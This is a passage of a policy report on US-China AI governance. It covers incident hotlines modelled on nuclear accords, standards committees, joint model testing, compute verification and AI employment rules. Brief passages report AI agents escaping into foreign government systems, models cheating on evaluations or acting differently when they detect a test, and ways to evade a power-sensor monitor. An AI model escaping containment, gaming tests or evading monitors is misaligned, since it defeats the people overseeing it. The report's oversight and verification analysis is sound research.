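| 1971 accidents agreement | A possible nuclear explosion or a suspicious warning signal that could risk war | "Immediately" | No list | The hotline, for urgent messages |
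| 1986 convention | A radioactive release that may cross a border and matter for another country's safety | "Forthwith" | Time, place, cause, likely course, size of the release and weather data | Contact points on duty at all times, and the IAEA |
| 2026 AI channel | A "serious" incident, undefined | "Promptly", according to Bessent | Not public | Not public |

As written, the AI channel is closest to the 1963 hotline, since neither specifies what should trigger a message or what it should contain. This worked for the hotline because only the two leaders used it, and they could decide for themselves what counted as an emergency. AI alerts would come from companies and agencies, where a junior official may have to decide whether to wake a cabinet secretary. That official needs a written rule, so the 1986 convention is the better model. An AI version could require a short first message within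 hours and fuller data as they become available.

The 1971 agreement has two other features worth copying. It covers unexplained events, so a government can send a message before it knows what has happened. It also includes a duty to make a weapon harmless, and the obvious equivalent for an escaped agent is a duty on the developer to try to shut it down.

The 1986 convention also shows the limits of a duty to notify. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium that scientists traced to the southern Urals. Russia denied that the release came from any of its plants. Other countries knew about it because radiation drifts over borders and instruments can measure it. An escaped agent also leaves traces, but mostly in the private logs of the companies whose systems it enters, and those companies may not recognise it as an AI agent.

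The convention lets states choose whether to report accidents with nuclear weapons. An AI agreement would probably need a similar exception for military systems, though their accidents are the ones a rival is most likely to mistake for an attack.

### Calls that went unanswered

The United States and China have a poor record with crisis lines. When a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near Hainan in April 2001, the US ambassador spent hours trying to reach senior Chinese officials by phone. In 2008, the two defence ministries agreed to set up a direct line. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked for a call on a secure line and his Chinese counterpart declined. China's defence ministry said the American use of force had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

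The hotline equipment worked in 2023. Washington tends to see a hotline as a tool for when relations are bad, while Beijing has often treated contact as a reward for good behaviour. Chinese officers may also be unable to say anything until their leaders have settled on a position, which can take longer than the crisis allows.

The US and China had a hotline for cyber incidents, which Barack Obama and Xi agreed in 2015 to create as part of a dialogue on cybercrime. The dialogue's successor met once under Trump, in October 2017, and then lapsed. An AI channel that depends on the relationship between Trump and Xi could also lapse.

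Negotiators could reduce the risk by separating the technical alert from the political conversation. Duty officers on each side would have standing permission to acknowledge a message and pass the addresses to the affected company, and they would not discuss blame. Regular tests would show, well before an emergency, whether anyone picks up. The hotline's operators tested it every hour by sending each other harmless texts, and a similar routine between Washington and Beijing would cost almost nothing. A missed test would also be an early sign that one government was withdrawing.

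### Proposals for the agenda

Chinese commentators have asked for much more detail than either government has offered. Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, writes that the negotiators ran short of time in September and left specific problems for November. It proposes three topics in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*: how to grade AI risks, including what counts as a serious loss of control; which incidents to report, how fast and with what data, and what happens to a side that fails to report; and how to give more countries a say.

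The second proposal is surprisingly strict. A penalty for failing to report goes beyond anything in the 1971 agreement or the 1986 convention, and it may be unworkable, since neither power would let the other judge its compliance. The third would be hard for Washington to accept, because a channel shared by many countries would resemble the global governance that Washington rejects. It would still make sense technically, because OpenAI's agents entered German and Australian systems, and neither country would receive an alert under a US-China deal.

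Yuyuan Tantian also spoke to Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, who thinks the state could build trust and a framework with China before the federal government does. California has a reporting law and is home to most of the leading American developers. But a US state has no authority over foreign policy or intelligence, so it could share lessons from old incidents more easily than warnings about new ones.

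In the Caixin commentary, Gilad Abiri argues that notification helps only after something has gone wrong, so the dialogue should next cover what developers must do before they release a powerful system. This would bring the dialogue much closer to an international standard. The two powers also have the most to lose on this topic, because pre-release requirements can delay products.

American specialists mostly want to start smaller. At a Brookings event in October, Kyle Chan proposed "selective sharing", in which each side would first share limited information about incidents, some of it already public. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggested technical exchanges on how to test for loss of control, how to build test environments that an agent cannot escape, and how to evaluate models that behave differently when they notice they are being tested. James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated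 with China, thought arms control was the wrong framework for now because the two sides see the risks differently and lack the necessary data. Lewis preferred standards, principles and guidelines. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports all three views.

Several of these ideas come from a small community of scholars and former officials who have met for years in "track two" talks, where they discuss what their governments cannot yet say officially. Brookings and CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, have held such talks on AI since October 2019, more than four years before the Geneva meeting, according to CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). Another CISS publication argues that a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic, and that the two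 sides should look for red lines both can accept. The Lima statement is one such line, and the experts could help draw others, for example on whether AI may assess if an attack is under way.

Unofficial talks can't bind anyone. Chan stressed that Beijing's official approval matters because it allows Chinese participants to engage. But experts can rehearse an incident without either government admitting to one. They could start with an OpenAI agent's entry into the Australian Medicare statistics portal in June, which the company has already disclosed. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached individual patients' records. Each side would write the alert it would have wanted to receive, and official negotiators could use the differences between the two drafts as a first list of points to settle.

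## How technical standards are written, tested and verified

A promise to test frontier models before release needs three things to work across borders: a written specification of the test, laboratories that get comparable results from it, and a way to check what developers have done. American and Chinese experts already write specifications together, but their governments do not jointly test models. Most tools for checking compliance exist only as designs or experiments.

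### Writing a standard

The main committee for AI standards is SC 42, which ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) set up in 2017. In December 2020 ISO listed six published standards from the committee. ISO now lists 59 that support the UN's development goals.

Only national standards bodies vote, and each has one vote. The United States acts through the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a private non-profit, and China through the Standardization Administration of China, a government agency. Both countries are also participating members of the parent committee on information technology, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2026), which means they are expected to vote and send experts. A standard usually takes two to three years and goes through five stages:

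1. Someone, usually a national body, proposes a project. Two-thirds of the participating members that vote must approve it, and at least five must promise experts.
2. A working group of those experts writes a draft.
3. The national bodies comment on a committee draft. The committee looks for consensus, which ISO defines as the absence of sustained opposition on important points, and can fall back on a two-thirds vote.
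4. National bodies vote on a near-final draft. It passes if two-thirds of the participating members that vote approve it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Abstentions do not count.
5. If the text needs further technical changes, members vote again under the same thresholds. ISO and IEC then publish it.

If 30 participating members vote on a draft and nobody else does, eight votes against will defeat it. The United States and China have one vote each, so they would need six more to block a text that both disliked. Neither can veto a draft alone, as it could in a forum that works by consensus, but either can ignore the published standard.

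ISO/IEC 42001, which SC 42 completed in December 2023, is an example of a standard this process produces. To be certified, an organisation must adopt an AI policy, give named people responsibility for it, and assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on individuals and society. It must also audit itself, have senior managers review the results, and correct any problems. An annex lists 38 controls on matters such as data quality and suppliers, and the organisation must justify any that it leaves out. Independent auditors, not ISO, issue the certificates, and they mainly check whether the organisation follows its own procedures. An auditor visiting a chatbot company would ask to see its risk assessment but would not normally try to get harmful answers from the chatbot.

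### How a voluntary standard becomes hard to avoid

World trade rules give voluntary international standards some legal force. Under a World Trade Organization (WTO) agreement on technical barriers to trade, a government that regulates a product must base its rules on the relevant international standard, unless that standard would be an ineffective or inappropriate way to reach a legitimate goal. In 2002 Peru won a case under this rule against the European Union, which had to change its law. The law had reserved the name "sardines" for one European species, while a voluntary international food standard let sellers use the name for other species with a qualifier, such as "Pacific sardines".

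A country could bring a similar case against a government that required imported medical scanners to pass a domestic AI test instead of an ISO one. A case about a chatbot that runs on foreign servers would be harder to bring, because the agreement covers goods and not services. Governments can also invoke national security in their defense. The WTO has had no working appeals body since 2019, so a government that loses can stall the case by appealing.

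Buyers can act faster than trade courts. A hospital, for example, can accept bids only from suppliers certified to ISO/IEC 42001. Governments that join the WTO's procurement agreement, which include the United States but not China, agree to base their technical specifications on international standards where these exist. The EU goes further. Under its AI Act, a company that follows certain European standards is presumed to comply with the law.

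Two other bodies also write AI standards. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, has governments as members, though companies can pay to take part. Its AI standards deal mostly with networks, video and other communications, and developing countries with few specialists of their own often adopt them as national policy. In the IEEE, an engineers' association based in the United States, individuals or companies vote instead of countries. At least 75% of a ballot group must return a vote, and 75% of those voting yes or no must approve. The IEEE 7001 standard defines measurable levels of transparency for autonomous systems, so a buyer can specify how much a robot must be able to explain about its own behaviour.

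### Objections to the committees and their standards

Critics say powerful states and large companies dominate this work. ANSI runs SC 42's secretariat, and the committee's chair, Wael Diab, worked for Huawei when he took the post. The Financial Times reported in 2019 that Chinese companies including ZTE and Dahua were proposing standards at the ITU for facial recognition, a technology they also sold. The new World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) raises similar worries. SESEC, a European standards office in China, notes in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) that most of WAICO's 37 members have limited technology of their own. It leaves open whether they will adopt Chinese-led standards.

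The safeguards usually cited against capture constrain states better than companies. Voting rules stop any one country from pushing a text through, and rivals in the same working group watch each other closely. But a multinational can place employees in several national delegations, and most of the content is settled before countries vote. Consumers International and the European Trade Union Confederation can read and comment on SC 42's documents, but they have no vote and far less money than companies to spend on years of meetings. Paying for their experts to take part would probably do more to balance company influence than changing the voting thresholds.

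Critics also complain that management standards do not measure safety. This is true of ISO/IEC 42001, which sets no score that a model must reach. A company could hold a valid certificate and release a model that helps people attack power grids, provided it had assessed the risk and recorded its decision. Defenders answer that many accidents come from ordinary carelessness, such as nobody being responsible for a known fault, and that a management system catches such lapses. SC 42 has also published technical reports on testing, including one on assessing the robustness of neural networks.

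Both sides have a point, but the defence doesn't help much with frontier models. The main worry about them is what they can do, and nobody can learn that from paperwork, however careful, without running a test.

### Getting two laboratories to agree

Suppose laboratories in two countries test whether a model can turn a published security fix into a working attack. Their results will be comparable only if they agree on the task, their access to the model, the scoring and the threshold.

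The task has to be the same, or at least equally hard. In its guide, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes, suggests that testers use 70–80% of the questions to find the prompts that work best and report results only on the rest. Tuning prompts on the same questions used for the reported score would inflate it.

Test results depend just as much on what access the testers have. Two laboratories will measure different things if one tests the public version of a model, which refuses dangerous requests, and the other tests it with the safeguards switched off. The same model can also perform worse on one company's servers than on another's, for example because the host has compressed it to save money. Outside testers often depend on the developer for access, which gives the developer some influence over them. AI Evaluator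 Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), a letter with more than 100 signatories, says that evaluators working inside AI companies should keep full editorial control and accept no payment that depends on their findings.

The scoring method can change a test's result. Suppose a model succeeds on one attempt in five at every task. A laboratory that allows one attempt per task will report a score of about 20%. A laboratory that allows five attempts and counts any success will report about 67%, because the chance of failing five times in a row is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. If the two governments have agreed to hold back any model that scores above 50% but use these different scoring methods, one will hold this model back and the other will release it.

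Chance adds to the difference between laboratories' scores. With 100 independent questions and a true score of 50%, the standard error is 5 percentage points. Two laboratories that each draw their own 100 questions could easily differ by 10 points even if neither makes a mistake. Using more questions would reduce this variation, but good questions are expensive to write and become useless if they leak.

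Two laboratories that agree on everything could still get the same wrong result. Models sometimes cheat, for example by finding the answers online, and may behave differently when they detect signs of a test. The network's guide tells testers to read transcripts and report any evidence of either, but it also warns that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

### The government institutes' joint tests

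The network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* reports that it changed its name and mandate at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025. The new name omits the word "safety". The members are Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. Britain coordinates the network, according to Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation*.

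The members had run three joint exercises by July 2025. The first was a trial run on an openly available model from Meta. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, describes the second, which tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Testers gave two open-weight models more than 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages, including Mandarin. The strength of the safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm, as did the reliability of AI graders, which many laboratories use instead of people to mark answers. A model that passes in English may therefore need testing again in Swahili, with human markers checking a sample.

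The third exercise examined AI agents, covering leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). Participants focused more on methodological problems than on scores. That was sensible, because an agent's result depends on which tools it has and how long it may work, and laboratories had no common practice on either.

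The Australian department and UK AISI list neither China nor the United States among the participants in the language and agent exercises. China is not a member of the network, but the United States is. The United States has more influence over the written guidance, which draws most heavily on a NIST draft. The guidance is public, so Chinese laboratories can use it.

American and Chinese specialists have worked on testing outside the network. CNAS (2024) describes nearly two years of unofficial talks, with participants from both countries and elsewhere, on a document about testing military AI. American hopes for the new AI dialogue include official exchanges on testing. Such exchanges could follow a rule that Canada's institute suggests in ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, which is to publish enough for others to understand and trust the result but withhold details that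 could help someone build a weapon.

### Checking what developers do

Test results are of little use if a developer can train a second, more dangerous model in secret. A verifier has to confirm that declared computing work is what the developer says it is, and that there is no large undeclared work elsewhere. Most proposals for doing this rely on the chips, because they are physical objects made in a few factories. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rated 20 chip-based mechanisms and found that the ones most useful for a treaty are also the least developed.

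| Method | What it detects | What it misses | What it could expose | Does it exist? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip records and location checks | Chips that go missing after manufacture | Chips sold before records began, and what any chip is doing | Customers, suppliers and sites | Trade data, yes. A full registry is feasible soon |
| Data-centre inspection | Undeclared equipment at a known site | Hidden sites, and activity between visits | Layout and hardware | Inspectors could start now |
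| Satellite images and electricity data | Large undeclared sites | Small or disguised sites | Locations and power use | Yes |
| Monitoring inside the chip | How much computing it does, and possibly which programs it runs | Older chips, and chips that someone has tampered with | Models, data and code, if security fails | Basic features only |
| Power sensors and network taps | Work that does not match the declaration | Small amounts of hidden work | Patterns of use, and data if a tap is insecure | Experiments and designs |
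| Re-running samples of declared work | False accounts of training | Work that nobody declared | Models, data and code, without a secure site | Research methods only |
| Whistleblowers and staff interviews | Any breach that staff know about | Small, loyal teams | Trade secrets unrelated to the breach | Yes, though not for an AI treaty |

To check a chip's location, a trusted server sends it a coded challenge and times the reply. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds must be within 300 kilometres of the server. Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen servers would be enough and would cost less than $1 million over several years.

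Old chips are harder to account for. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, report that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, but that around a million might stay unaccounted for. They consider hidden sites the weakest point of any agreement. A hundred chips fit in a shipping container that looks ordinary from the outside. In one study, software that looked for data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts, enough to power about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but missed all four smaller sites.

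How much this matters depends on the limit governments choose. Four published treaty proposals would ban training runs above limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. If an H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, a hidden site would reach those limits in roughly the following times.

| Chips at the site | 10²⁴ operations | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
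| 1,000 | 29 days | 10 months | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 10 months |

Satellites could therefore help to enforce the highest limit, because a site small enough to escape detection would take years to exceed it. They could not enforce the lowest limit, which 1,000 chips would exceed within a month. Developers also learn to get the same ability from less computing, so governments would have to lower the limit over time, making it harder to enforce. Deliberate concealment would make enforcement harder still, and Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out hidden sites of up to 100,000 chips. Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend tracking the chips themselves rather than relying on a search for rogue data centres.

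At known sites, the difficulty is finding out what the chips are doing. Monitors inside the chips would give the clearest view, but neither Beijing nor Washington would have much reason to trust a monitor in the other country's chips. Ansari cites an estimate that such features would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that chips with them would take another four years to become common enough. Existing security features are also fragile. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* cites a count of 55 weaknesses found in Intel's and AMD's security features in 2024 alone.

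Separate devices avoid some of this because both governments can help design them and take samples apart. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a sensor on a chip's power cable that was calibrated on permitted work and then flagged anything else. In the main trial, it caught all 188 episodes of hidden training, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. But if the operator secretly trains a model while inspectors record the baseline of permitted work, the sensor can later miss hidden training and give no sign that it is failing.

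Kimpson used one chip and a tiny model. At the same false-alarm rate, separate sensors on 10,000 chips would raise more than 1,100 false alarms an hour, so a verifier would need to combine readings before sending anyone to inspect. Network taps, which copy the data passing between machines, are at an earlier stage. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) offers a schematic design for a tap that both sides could trust, but does not cover how to decide whether the recorded work was allowed.

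An inspector can check a developer's training record by re-running a random sample of the declared work. If 5% of the record is false, repeating 60 randomly chosen segments gives about a 95% chance of hitting at least one false segment, though a clever forgery might survive the check. The bigger problem is that the inspector needs the developer's code and data. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) proposes a neutral data centre that both governments would build and guard. The developer would first hand over a digital fingerprint of its files, which would expose any later changes without revealing the content. The neutral site would then run the checks and release only the results. Nobody has built such a site, and each government would worry that the other had found a way to read its files.

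Whistleblower programmes need no new technology, and an employee may know about a secret project that no sensor can detect. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) expects foreign inspectors to benefit most, because they have few other ways to learn about hidden chips. But an employee who reports a secret state project in China could face prison, and Americans who report on classified systems also take serious legal risks. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests regular private meetings between staff and inspectors, with questions limited to an agreed list, but few governments would allow such meetings at a military site.

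Experts disagree about how soon these verification methods could work. Harack and colleagues think that sensors and other devices outside the chip might take as little as several months of focused work, and that governments could verify rules on data-centre computing after five years of serious effort. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* is more cautious and lists many unsolved technical problems. Later work supports the more cautious view, because more than a year on, the evidence for the most promising devices is still a few laboratory experiments and designs. The five years of serious effort have hardly begun.

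### What can go ahead without a political agreement

Committees can keep writing standards even when relations between the United States and China are poor, as long as governments let their experts attend. In May 2019 the IEEE barred Huawei employees from reviewing papers because it feared breaking American export controls. It reversed the decision within days, and the US Commerce Department later changed its rules to let American companies share some technology with blacklisted firms in standards work.

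Laboratories can already exchange testing methods, run the same harmless tasks on open-weight models and compare the results. A Chinese institute could do this with Singapore or Britain before doing so with the United States. Governments would have to approve any exchange that involved secret models or tests of weapons knowledge. They would also have to decide which test score should stop a release, because that choice means weighing the value of a product against a danger to the public.

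Verification depends most on politics, since inspectors can't enter a data centre without permission. Without it, a government can still watch by satellite, protect its own whistleblowers and pay for prototypes. Harack and colleagues also suggest building AI data centres away from weapons sites and other secret facilities, a cheap precaution that would let a later government admit inspectors without exposing those facilities.

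## What a standard on AI and employment would have to say

AI has not caused widespread job losses so far, but in the United States it may be making some entry-level jobs harder to get. That complicates an employment standard, because most labour rules protect people who already have a job and do little for people trying to get one.

### Which jobs AI could change

The International Labour Organization (ILO), a UN agency, has an index of how exposed each occupation is to generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code. Exposure is the share of a job's tasks that AI could perform or change. Paweł Gmyrek, Janine Berg and colleagues published the current version in *Generative AI and jobs* (2025). According to Harrington's *What ILO’s Global Index tells us about GenAI and jobs*, they used nearly 30,000 tasks and more than 50,000 human assessments. Workers and experts judged how far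 AI could do some of the tasks, and the researchers used AI models to extend those judgements to the rest.

The index then sorts exposed occupations into four levels, from those where AI could do a few tasks to those where it could do nearly all of them, such as data-entry clerks. *Generative AI and Jobs: A Refined Global Index of Occupational Exposure* (Párraga Pérez, 2025) reports that about a quarter of the world's workers have some exposure and only 3.3% are in the top level. Clerical work is the most exposed, which is one reason women are more exposed than men. Aix-Marseille University's *Generative AI and Jobs* puts the exposed share of employment at 11% in low-income countries and 34% in rich ones.

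The ratings do not forecast job losses. A company may keep its clerks because the software costs too much, or because cheaper service brings in more customers. The ratings also draw on Polish labour data, and a bookkeeper in Lagos may spend the day quite differently from one in Warsaw.

### What has happened to employment

The most detailed evidence comes from American payrolls. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, followed 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month from January 2021 to June 2026. They found no sign of economy-wide job losses. Employment in their sample rose by about 6% after November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and by about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI.

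Workers aged 22 to 25 did worse. Since 2022, their employment has fallen by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and risen by about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the exposed occupations is now 19% lower than it would be if it had kept pace with the others, compared with 15% lower a year earlier. Companies mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more, and the declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to replace tasks rather than to help with them.

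Brynjolfsson and colleagues present these facts as descriptive and do not say that AI caused the gap. Some of the gap predates ChatGPT, it shrinks when they control for education, and it is larger in their sample than in national surveys. But it kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and experienced workers in the same occupations show no similar pattern. AI is probably part of the cause, though nobody yet knows how large a part.

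Other American studies have mixed results. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) cites one that found no systematic difference between more and less exposed occupations in a government household survey, and another that found junior employment falling relative to senior employment at companies that adopt AI. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used later data from the household survey, and its result for young workers is compatible with the payroll gap. The effect may therefore have been too small or too recent for the earlier survey study to detect.

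The best evidence that AI has had little effect on the labor market comes from Denmark. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) linked surveys about chatbots to official employment records. The surveys behind their earlier paper, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, covered 25,000 workers and 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations. Most employers had adopted chatbots and many workers had new tasks, but *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* rules out average effects on earnings or hours of more than 2% two years after ChatGPT's release. An average can hide a larger effect on a small group. If young workers were 5% of staff, a 19% shortfall among them would reduce the total by only about 1%. However, Humlum and Vestergaard also looked at early-career workers and concluded that AI adoption was not the main reason for the decline in their employment in Denmark.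 The Danish estimates stop about a year and a half before the American ones, and AI agents have become much more capable since then.

Employers' own statements suggest a bigger effect. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which tracks layoff announcements, counted 142,393 US job cuts attributed to AI from January to November 2026, up from 54,694 a year earlier and 21% of all announced cuts (Giella 2026, *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*). Yet New York has asked employers since 2025 whether AI contributed to a mass layoff, and none said it had in the first year. Companies may prefer to blame AI rather than weak sales when they talk to investors, but avoid mentioning AI to a labour department.

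There seems to be no comparable payroll study for China. Researchers rely mainly on job advertisements. *The Pulse Beneath the Job Title* (2026), for example, uses 750 million of them. Advertisements can show what employers ask for, but not how many people they employ or dismiss.

### Six parts of a common standard

A standard would first have to set out how to count jobs lost to AI, since its other rules are hard to judge without that count. It could count a job loss as caused by AI if the employer would not have cut the job at that time without the AI. U.S. Congress' *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025), a bipartisan Senate proposal, uses a looser test. It would require listed companies and federal agencies to report each quarter how many people they had laid off for reasons "substantially due" to AI, as well as hires, retraining and vacated posts that they had decided not to fill.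 The bill does not define "substantially", so two companies could report similar layoffs differently.

The bill would also miss much of the slowdown in hiring, because it counts an unfilled post only if somebody held it in the previous quarter. A growing company that used to add 50 graduates a year and now adds none would have nothing to report. A better approach would be to add each worker's occupation to the wage records employers already file, as Liya Palagashvili of the Mercatus Center, a think tank, suggested to senators, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts* (2026). Statisticians could then compare jobs exposed to AI with others, and employers would not have to judge their own motives.

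Notice means telling workers and the authorities about layoffs a fixed time in advance. Consultation also requires the employer to discuss alternatives with workers' representatives while it can still change the plan. To require either, a standard has to specify how many layoffs within what period trigger the duty, and what the employer must disclose.

The standard would also have to set a minimum for retraining, or an hour-long video would satisfy the rule. An employer could get credit only if it pays for the course and the worker's time, and the course leads to a specific vacancy or a recognised qualification.

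A standard would have to say how much of a lost wage income support replaces, for how long, and who qualifies. Workers should not have to prove that AI caused their job loss. Two clerks who lose identical jobs need the same help, and requiring proof would lead to years of disputes. Under a bill that US Senate Democrats proposed in October, benefits could last 52 weeks, instead of up to 26, once unemployment reaches 8.5% (Blake 2026, *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*). This would help in a general slump, but it would give no extra weeks to clerks who lose their jobs to AI while the rest of the economy is hiring.

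A law that California's governor signed in September is a usable model for rules on management by algorithm. Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) explains that employers may not rely solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss anyone. If an employer relies primarily on such a system, a person must corroborate the decision with relevant information. A June draft, summarised by the California Legislature, listed personnel files, work samples and witness interviews as possible evidence. Without such a list, the reviewer might approve whatever the software recommends.

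Sharing the gains is the least developed part. A standard could define the gain as the wages a company saves in a year minus what it spends on the AI. Workers could receive a share as higher pay, shorter hours or payments to those who lose their jobs, or governments could tax the gain. Any fixed share would be a political choice, and companies would have an incentive to underreport the gain.

### A company replaces 200 of 1,000 support staff

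Suppose a publicly traded American company has 1,000 people answering customers' questions, some employed by a contractor in the Philippines. It installs an AI assistant, and within a quarter 200 of those jobs are gone. The breakdown below is invented.

| What happened | People | Displaced by AI? | Where the US bill would count them |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company laid them off because the AI answers their customers | 90 | Yes | Layoffs |
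| The company laid them off because it dropped a product | 20 | No | Nowhere |
| They resigned, and the company leaves their posts empty because of the AI | 30 | No, but the jobs are gone | Unfilled posts |
| The company retrained them for other jobs | 20 | No | Retraining |
| They lost their jobs at the contractor when the company cut its contract because of the AI | 40 | Yes | Nowhere |

AI has therefore displaced 130 people and removed 180 posts. It would be truthful for a headline to use either number, or for the company to report only 90 layoffs. Read literally, the bill also classes the posts of laid-off and retrained employees as unfilled posts, so adding up its categories would count some jobs twice.

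An inspector could check the company's account against its workload. If the AI answers only 5% of the questions, it probably does not explain the loss of nearly a fifth of the jobs.

Under California's new notice law, the company would have to give 60 days' warning if it laid off all 110 employees at one site within 30 days. The law applies to layoffs of 50 or more at sites with at least 75 workers, according to the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 951* (2026). The company would have to state in the notice that AI was the reason for 90 of the layoffs, which tasks the AI will take over and what type of system it is. But if the company spread the layoffs evenly over three months, it would lay off about 37 people a month and would not have to give notice. A common standard could close this gap by counting layoffs over six months or a year.

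A duty to consult might change the outcome more than a duty to give notice would. Workers' representatives could point out that 30 people resign every quarter, so the company could cut the other 90 posts in nine months without dismissing anyone. That would protect the current staff, but not the young people who would otherwise have replaced those who left.

The retraining rule would require the company to offer retraining to the 90 as well, but only if it has jobs for them to move into. Income support would cover all 110 laid-off Americans, including the 20 whom AI did not displace. The 40 Filipinos would depend on the Philippine unemployment benefit, which lasts at most two months. If software had picked the 90 names, the rule on algorithms would require a person to check each choice.

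To estimate the gains, suppose each American post costs $50,000 a year and each Philippine one $15,000. The 90 layoffs, the 30 unfilled posts and the smaller contract save $6.6 million a year. If the AI costs $2.6 million, the net gain is $4 million. Splitting 10% of that among the 130 displaced people would give each about $3,100. That is less than a month's pay for the Americans but about two and a half months' pay for the Filipinos, so it matters a good deal whether the rule covers workers abroad.

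### What US and Chinese law require now

American law makes it easy to replace a worker with AI, while Chinese law makes it expensive to do so by dismissal.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissal because of AI | Usually legal, since most employees have no protection against dismissal without cause | The employer needs a legal ground, and adopting AI has not been enough in published cases |
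| Notice and consultation | Large employers must give 60 days' notice of mass layoffs. Workers without a union have no general right to consultation | For 20 or more layoffs, or 10% of staff, the employer must explain the plan 30 days ahead, hear workers' views and report to the authorities |
| Reporting AI as the cause | New York, Connecticut and California, in layoff notices. Federal bills are pending | No general duty |
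| Unemployment benefit | Usually up to 26 weeks | Up to 24 months after long contributions, but at a low rate |
| Management by algorithm | No general federal rule. California will require a human check | Since 2022, platforms must protect the pay and rest of workers whom their algorithms direct |

The best-known Chinese case concerns a quality-assurance supervisor in Hangzhou named Zhou, who checked the answers of AI models until the models took over the work. According to the Hangzhou government's *Chinese court defends labor rights in new AI-replacement case* (2026), the company offered Zhou a lower post at 15,000 yuan a month instead of 25,000, and ended the contract when Zhou refused. Chinese law permits dismissal when a "major change in the objective circumstances", usually something like a merger or relocation, makes a contract impossible to perform. The court found that AI replacement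 was not such a change and that the pay cut was too large for the offer to count as reasonable.

A Beijing arbitration panel had reached a similar conclusion about a map data collector. The panel reasoned that the company had chosen AI to stay competitive and could not shift the risk of that choice onto its employee. An employer that loses such a case can owe double the statutory severance pay, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026).

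These decisions don't ban AI layoffs. They concerned individual dismissals, and one Chinese court's ruling doesn't formally bind another. China's Labour Contract Law also has separate rules for mass layoffs, which allow them on grounds of major technological innovation if the employer has first tried to change the workers' contracts. A Chinese version of the support company might be able to use those rules for its 90 layoffs. Still, officials published both decisions as model cases, so employers and lower courts can see what Beijing wants. Fortune (2026) links this to the party's concern for stability in the labour market while the economy slows and youth unemployment is high. Stricter dismissal rules may not help young people, though, because employers have more reason not to hire people they can't easily dismiss.

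Most of the new law in the United States is about information. CalMatters' *SB 951* (2026) shows that early drafts of California's notice law required 90 days' notice before as few as 25 layoffs, gave displaced workers first claim on other jobs at larger companies, and made employers report when they stopped hiring for a role because of AI. The bill passed without any of these requirements. A state agency must now study hiring and report by January 2028, after many more graduates have looked for their first job. The separate rule on automated dismissals starts in July 2027, according to Allwork.Space.

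Neither the US nor China makes companies share the gains from AI with the workers it displaces. The two countries would find it easiest to agree on how to count these workers, because both lack good data and neither would have to change its dismissal law.

### Whether employment rules need the two powers

When a company replaces its staff with AI, most of the harm stays in the country where they worked. That country pays the unemployment benefits and loses the income tax, and its politicians face the voters. So it has a reason to act whatever Washington and Beijing do. China's courts and California's legislature have both acted.

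Competition on cost has the opposite effect. The California Chamber of Commerce opposed both of the state's main AI employment bills, citing compliance costs and possible penalties. The strength of this effect depends on the rule. In the example, 60 days' pay for 110 people would cost the company about $900,000 once, even if they did no useful work. A rule that forced it to keep the posts would cost $4 million every year. A company would be unlikely to leave a country over the one-time payment, but it might well move work abroad to avoid the annual cost.

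In the two-country game, *h* now falls only on the country that skips the rule, so an agreement helps only when *h* is between *c* and *a* + *c*. The advantage *a* is small for a notice rule, so this range is narrow and the countries have little to negotiate about.

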